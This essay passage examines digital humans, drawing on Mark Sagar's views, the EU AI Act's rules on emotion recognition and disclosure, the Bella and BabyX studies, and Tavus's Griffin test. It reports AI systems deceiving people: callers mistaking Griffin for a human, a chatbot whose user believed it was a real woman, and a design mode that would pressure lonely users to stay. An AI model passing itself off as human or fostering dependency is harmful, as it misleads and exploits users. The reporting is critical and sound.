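The teacher and the colleague that Sagar describes would both watch the user's face for signs of emotion. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems for inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that the scientific basis is doubtful, because emotional expression varies so much between cultures, situations and even moments in one person's life, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring.

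The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions and tone of voice. Software may detect that a pupil is smiling, but it may not infer that the pupil is happy. In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on the medical exception to monitor staff for burnout. Under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to judge students' interest or attention. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that recognizes emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

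The ban mostly doesn't cover Sagar's confused customer. According to the guidelines, a call centre may track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. Emotion recognition that the Act permits generally counts as high-risk, and organisations that use it must inform the people exposed to it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind and to August 2028 for some others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

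A digital teacher in a European school could therefore still have an expressive face and look puzzled when it did not understand a question. It probably could not lawfully detect puzzlement in a pupil's face, which Sagar considers half of the exchange. It could still respond to what the pupil typed, because the guidelines do not treat written text as biometric data, but a confused pupil would have to tell it that they were lost.

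## Trust, empathy and the risk of deception

A face can make a machine easier to understand, but it can also make people forget that they are talking to one. Sagar argues that a digital human should prompt the reactions people have to another person, while its users should always know that it is artificial.

### Like a person, but never mistaken for one

When Lee asked whether AI should carry markers to distinguish it from humans, Sagar replied, "Yes, 100%." He said Soul Machines did not make fully photorealistic models that fool people. But he wanted a virtual doctor to look serious and fairly realistic, because a patient would find a cartoon doctor inappropriate. He said anyone who goes as far as a deepfake has to keep the user "continuously aware" that the character isn't real. The aim is to help and empower people, not to manipulate them.

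He similarly told Techopedia that a digital person should have realistic human expressions but not be so realistic that it passes for a video of someone. On this approach, the slightly synthetic face reminds users throughout a call that they aren't talking to a human, whereas they can forget a notice given at the start.

Sagar also told Thought Economics that a digital person must not create dependency, and that his company would not work with politics, sex or weapons. In the same interview, he said that the World Health Organization's digital person, Florence, might help people stop smoking because her presence turns a visit to a web page into "more of a social contract". People always feel more compelled to act, he said, when they are dealing with another person.

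That explanation is hard to reconcile with his rule. The smoker knows Florence isn't another person, so the method works only if the smoker responds to her partly as if she were. Few people would object to this when the goal is to give up cigarettes, but the same response would help a company sell loans. Whether the company is helping or manipulating the user depends on what it wants and whether the user would agree to it, not on the face itself.

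### Compassion and the photo album

Sagar told Lee that he would like future AI to be compassionate and to understand people's struggles. But he said that a digital model would never understand human suffering without living a human life, which he did not expect to happen. Without that experience, he said, it could have only an abstract idea of suffering, though it could still relate to people.

These remarks are compatible if compassion means responding well to someone's trouble and understanding suffering means knowing what it feels like. A midwife who has never given birth can notice that a patient is frightened and help her. But on Sagar's account, a digital human that told a grieving widow "I know how you feel" would be telling her something false.

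Lee also asked whether people owe AI anything, such as kindness or not shutting it down. Sagar thought that stage was very far off. He compared switching off C-3PO to deleting a photo album of the last ten years of a person's life, which that person has shared with friends and family. The pictures are only pixels, but losing them would hurt because they bring back experiences people had together. People would feel a similar loss if C-3PO were switched off, whether or not C-3PO minded. Even if its memories were stored in the cloud, people would feel that those memories belonged in its body.

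The comparison to an album gives people a reason to preserve a machine without deciding whether it feels anything. But it gives the machine itself no claim to be preserved, since the owners of an album may delete it if they like. A good backup also prevents most of the loss.

The company that runs a digital human also controls the record of the user's history with it. The company can raise the price, alter the character or go into receivership, as Soul Machines did. The more history a user shares with the character, the harder it becomes to leave, which is a kind of dependency even if nobody designed it.

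### A week with Bella

During the pandemic, Loveys, Sagar and colleagues (2021), in *A Digital Human for Delivering a Remote Loneliness and Stress Intervention*, tested a digital human called Bella with people at high risk from Covid. They recruited 30 adults around Auckland, 22 aged 70 or over and eight younger people with a medical condition. They randomly assigned half to start using Bella straight away and half to wait a week. Six of the older participants dropped out, leaving 12 people in each group.

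Participants visited Bella's website from home and were supposed to spend at least 15 minutes a day there for a week. Bella explained how stress affects the body, gave tips on mental health and set small challenges, such as getting back in touch with an old friend. Like Holly in the earlier trial, she followed a script with tags that triggered her facial expressions.

People used Bella more than the researchers had asked, for about 20 minutes a day on six days out of seven. Their opinions of her were lukewarm. On scales from 1 to 7, she averaged 4.39 for promoting resilience and well-being, and 4.09 both for easing loneliness and for willingness to use her again. The most popular part was apparently an exercise that asked people to get in touch with a friend. It averaged 5.95, and all 20 people who opened the exercise completed it. An email might also have prompted them to do this, but the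 trial didn't compare Bella with one.

Loneliness did not change. The group that started with Bella reported less stress than the waiting group, averaging 2.30 against 5.09 on a scale up to 16. Almost the same gap existed before anyone had met her, so it does not show whether she helped. The trial was too small and too short to rule out a benefit, and the participants were not very lonely to begin with. Loveys and colleagues ran it mainly to find out whether a full trial would be practical.

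The written comments bear more directly on deception. One participant heard compassion in Bella's voice and compared talking to her to confession with a priest. Another disliked remarks such as "I contacted my friend today" and found it weird that Bella was "pretending to be real". The developers had written such remarks because sharing personal details helps to build a relationship. This participant already knew that Bella was software and objected to her invented social life, so labelling her a "digital human" doesn't resolve the objection.

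The researchers also describe a "high oxytocin mode", which they left switched off. In this mode, a digital human shows attachment to the user and distress at separation, which can help to build a bond. That distress is part of simulating an infant in BabyX, but a companion for lonely adults that looked hurt every time the user said goodnight would pressure them to stay. It is hard to see how a product could use this mode and keep Sagar's promise about dependency.

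### What could go wrong with BabyX

Sagar and his fellow developers begin their discussion of BabyX's ethics with harm to the people who use it. Someone who is repeatedly cruel to a realistic baby on a screen might get used to cruelty and treat real babies worse. The closest evidence comes from research on violent video games, where even the large reviews disagree about whether aggression carries over into real life. The developers chose caution, partly because some studies found stronger effects in more realistic and immersive games, and BabyX is very realistic.

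They also worried that a person who has recently lost a baby, or cannot have one, might become attached to something that can't return the feeling. The developers suggested telling users beforehand that BabyX is not a real child. That would prevent a false belief, but a bereaved parent could still become attached despite knowing this.

They considered three safeguards:

- limiting what users can do, for example by allowing them to stroke only BabyX's upper arm
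- software that detects mistreatment and ends the session
- restricting access to the developers and to participants in ethically approved, closely supervised experiments

They adopted the restriction on access as the most practical for the time being.

The developers then asked whether mistreatment could be bad for BabyX itself. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that if a robot behaves roughly like a being with moral status, people should grant it the same status. The developers disagree, citing a simple version of their company's commercial digital human that works by rules such as "if user is angry, be worried". Its emotional behaviour is about as convincing as BabyX's, but they think it clearly deserves no moral consideration.

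BabyX has eight simulated neurochemicals, goals, memories with emotional associations and a way of attending to its own emotional state. Its developers concluded that it did not yet have moral status but might one day have a status comparable to that of a rat or mouse. They proposed that an ethics committee review the question periodically.

This goes further than the photo album, which gives people a reason to keep a machine whether or not it feels anything. If a later BabyX could suffer, people would have a reason not to frighten it even if nobody was fond of it.

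### Griffin and the one-minute call

Soul Machines stopped short of making characters that pass for human. Tavus, a San Francisco company, went further on 1 October 2026 with a research preview of a video system called Griffin. In its announcement, *Griffin*, Tavus says that 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with the system thought they had been talking to a real person.

In most earlier systems, one program turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and other programs produced a voice and a face. Each step added delay, and converting speech to text removed the speaker's tone. Griffin processes sound and pictures together and continues to process incoming speech while it talks. It can select whether to speak, nod or stay quiet several times during a single sentence. Technically, this is much closer to Sagar's jazz musicians than Holly's script was.

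Sina's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了* (2026) gives the fullest account of the study. Tavus recruited 54 people through an independent research platform and told them they would have a video call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they rated their partner on various qualities, and only the last question raised the possibility that the partner was not a real person. Of the 54 participants, 26 had taken Griffin for a human, compared with one of 41 for Tavus's previous system.

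That is a large improvement, and the comparison between the two systems is the most informative part of the study. The figure of 48% is harder to interpret. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 61%. The participants had no reason to expect a machine, so many probably weren't looking for one. Most of those who became suspicious did so within 20 seconds, and a longer call would have given the others more time to notice something.

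The study also had no group who spoke to a real human. If nearly everyone in such a group had recognised their partner as real, 48% would mean Griffin was far from indistinguishable from a human. But the final question might have made people doubt real partners too, in which case Griffin would be closer to that standard than it appears.

In the classic Turing test, which is stricter, a judge talks to a person and a machine and decides which is which. A judge who guessed would take the machine for the human half the time. In a text-only test of this kind, judges took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Griffin's 48% isn't comparable to the 50% expected from guessing, because its callers never had to choose between a person and a machine.

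Griffin also scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own behaviour in conversation on a test from the chipmaker Nvidia, based on 237 clips of real video conversations. Humans scored 3.92 and the next best system scored 2.80. Griffin was better than the humans at responding to a partner's emotions, but its typical response time was about 1.9 seconds, compared with roughly 0.9 for people.

Tavus gave only selected testers access to Griffin because the qualities that make it natural also make people think they are talking to a human, a concern Sagar would recognise. The company is working on a way to make disclosure compulsory. On its research page, Tavus promises "full disclosure", although the test depended on not telling people that Griffin was an AI.

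Other companies are moving faster. Nuance Labs opened its video characters Emma and Nora to the public in November 2026. Fox (2026) reported in *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* that the company had counted more than a million conversations and 100,000 hours of use by 23 November. That is about six minutes a conversation, several times longer than a call in the Griffin study. Visitors to the site presumably know they are talking to an AI, so their interest isn't evidence that Emma fools anyone.

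### The duty to disclose

European law now requires part of what Sagar asks for. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, obliges companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. That exception might cover a cartoon character, but a company that fooled nearly half the callers in its own study could hardly rely on it.

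Sagar's standard is stricter because he wants users to stay aware throughout. Under the Act, a company could give a clear notice at the start and then show a perfectly lifelike face for an hour. The law also does little about fraud, since a criminal impersonating someone's grandson won't give one.

### The case against counterfeit people

Six days after Griffin's release, the neuroscientist Anil Seth responded to it in Nautilus with *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026). He accepts that some humanlike behaviour in AI may be hard to avoid and can help, but he cannot think of any legitimate situation in which it is defensible for people to be unable to tell an avatar from a real person.

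Seth expects swindlers to take people's savings and companies to exploit loneliness. The technology reporter Kevin Roose raised the first fear too, calling Griffin a "trick old people into handing over their bank passwords machine" (Lyon, 2026, *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears*). Seth's larger concern is trust between people. Once a video call no longer shows that someone is real, people will suspect honest callers too, including those who never use AI.

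He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 2023 that "counterfeit people" could destroy civilisation. Dennett argues that democracy needs citizens to give informed consent. Whoever controls counterfeit people can direct citizens' attention and play on their fears until they accept policies that leave them open to further manipulation. Citizens may instead stop paying attention, which leaves them ignorant and passive.

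Sagar agrees with much of this. Years before Griffin, he rejected characters that fool people. By that standard, a 48% success rate at passing for human is a fault. He and Seth could both accept a helpful assistant that plainly looks artificial.

They disagree about how humanlike a plainly artificial character should be. Sagar wants it to trigger "all the signals of being a person". Seth had argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) that even AI that merely seems conscious is a bad idea. A clearly labelled digital human could still seem conscious, and Sagar's methods for making it a good communicator might well make it seem so. Part of Dennett's argument also applies even when people know they are dealing with a machine, because it can still hold their attention and play on their fears.

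A chatbot can seriously deceive someone without having a face. Lyon wrote that in 2025, a 76-year-old man believed "Big sis Billie", a text chatbot on Facebook, was a real woman and set out to visit her in New York. He fell on the way and died of his injuries days later. Better disclosure might have saved him, whatever the chatbot looked like.

### Knowing it is a machine and trusting it anyway

Sagar's position depends on disclosure to provide most of the protection for users. But people seem to respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one. In user trials of a commercial digital human, BabyX's developers often found that people bonded with it or worried that they had hurt its feelings. The company already had a policy against agents that pretend to be real people, so these users probably knew it was artificial.

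But people don't necessarily believe whatever a humanlike machine says. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief with a language model that argued against it. They varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and whether the model wrote in a humanlike tone. The conversations weakened the beliefs by similar amounts in every case, which suggests that people changed their minds because of the arguments. However, these were text chats based on facts, and a warm face might matter more when someone is asking for money or company.

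Appearance seems to affect trust. Seymour, Riemer and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Crossed the Uncanny Valley?* that people rated a realistic avatar as more trustworthy than a cartoonish one and felt more affinity for it. This supports Sagar's preference for a realistic virtual doctor, if the aim is for patients to trust it.

A more expressive face doesn't make an AI more trustworthy. Psychologists often divide trustworthiness into ability, goodwill and integrity, and better graphics improve none of these. A virtual doctor with a kinder face gives the same diagnosis as before. If patients trust it more, they will follow both its good and its bad advice more readily.

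An expressive face could earn trust if it also showed people when to trust the machine less. A virtual doctor that looked doubtful when its answer was unreliable would give the patient a reason to ask someone else. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the advice separately from the face, then counting how often people accept good and bad advice. If an expressive face led people to accept more good advice and reject more bad advice, the extra trust would be deserved. If people accepted more of both, the face would only be making the machine more persuasive, even to those who knew it was a machine.
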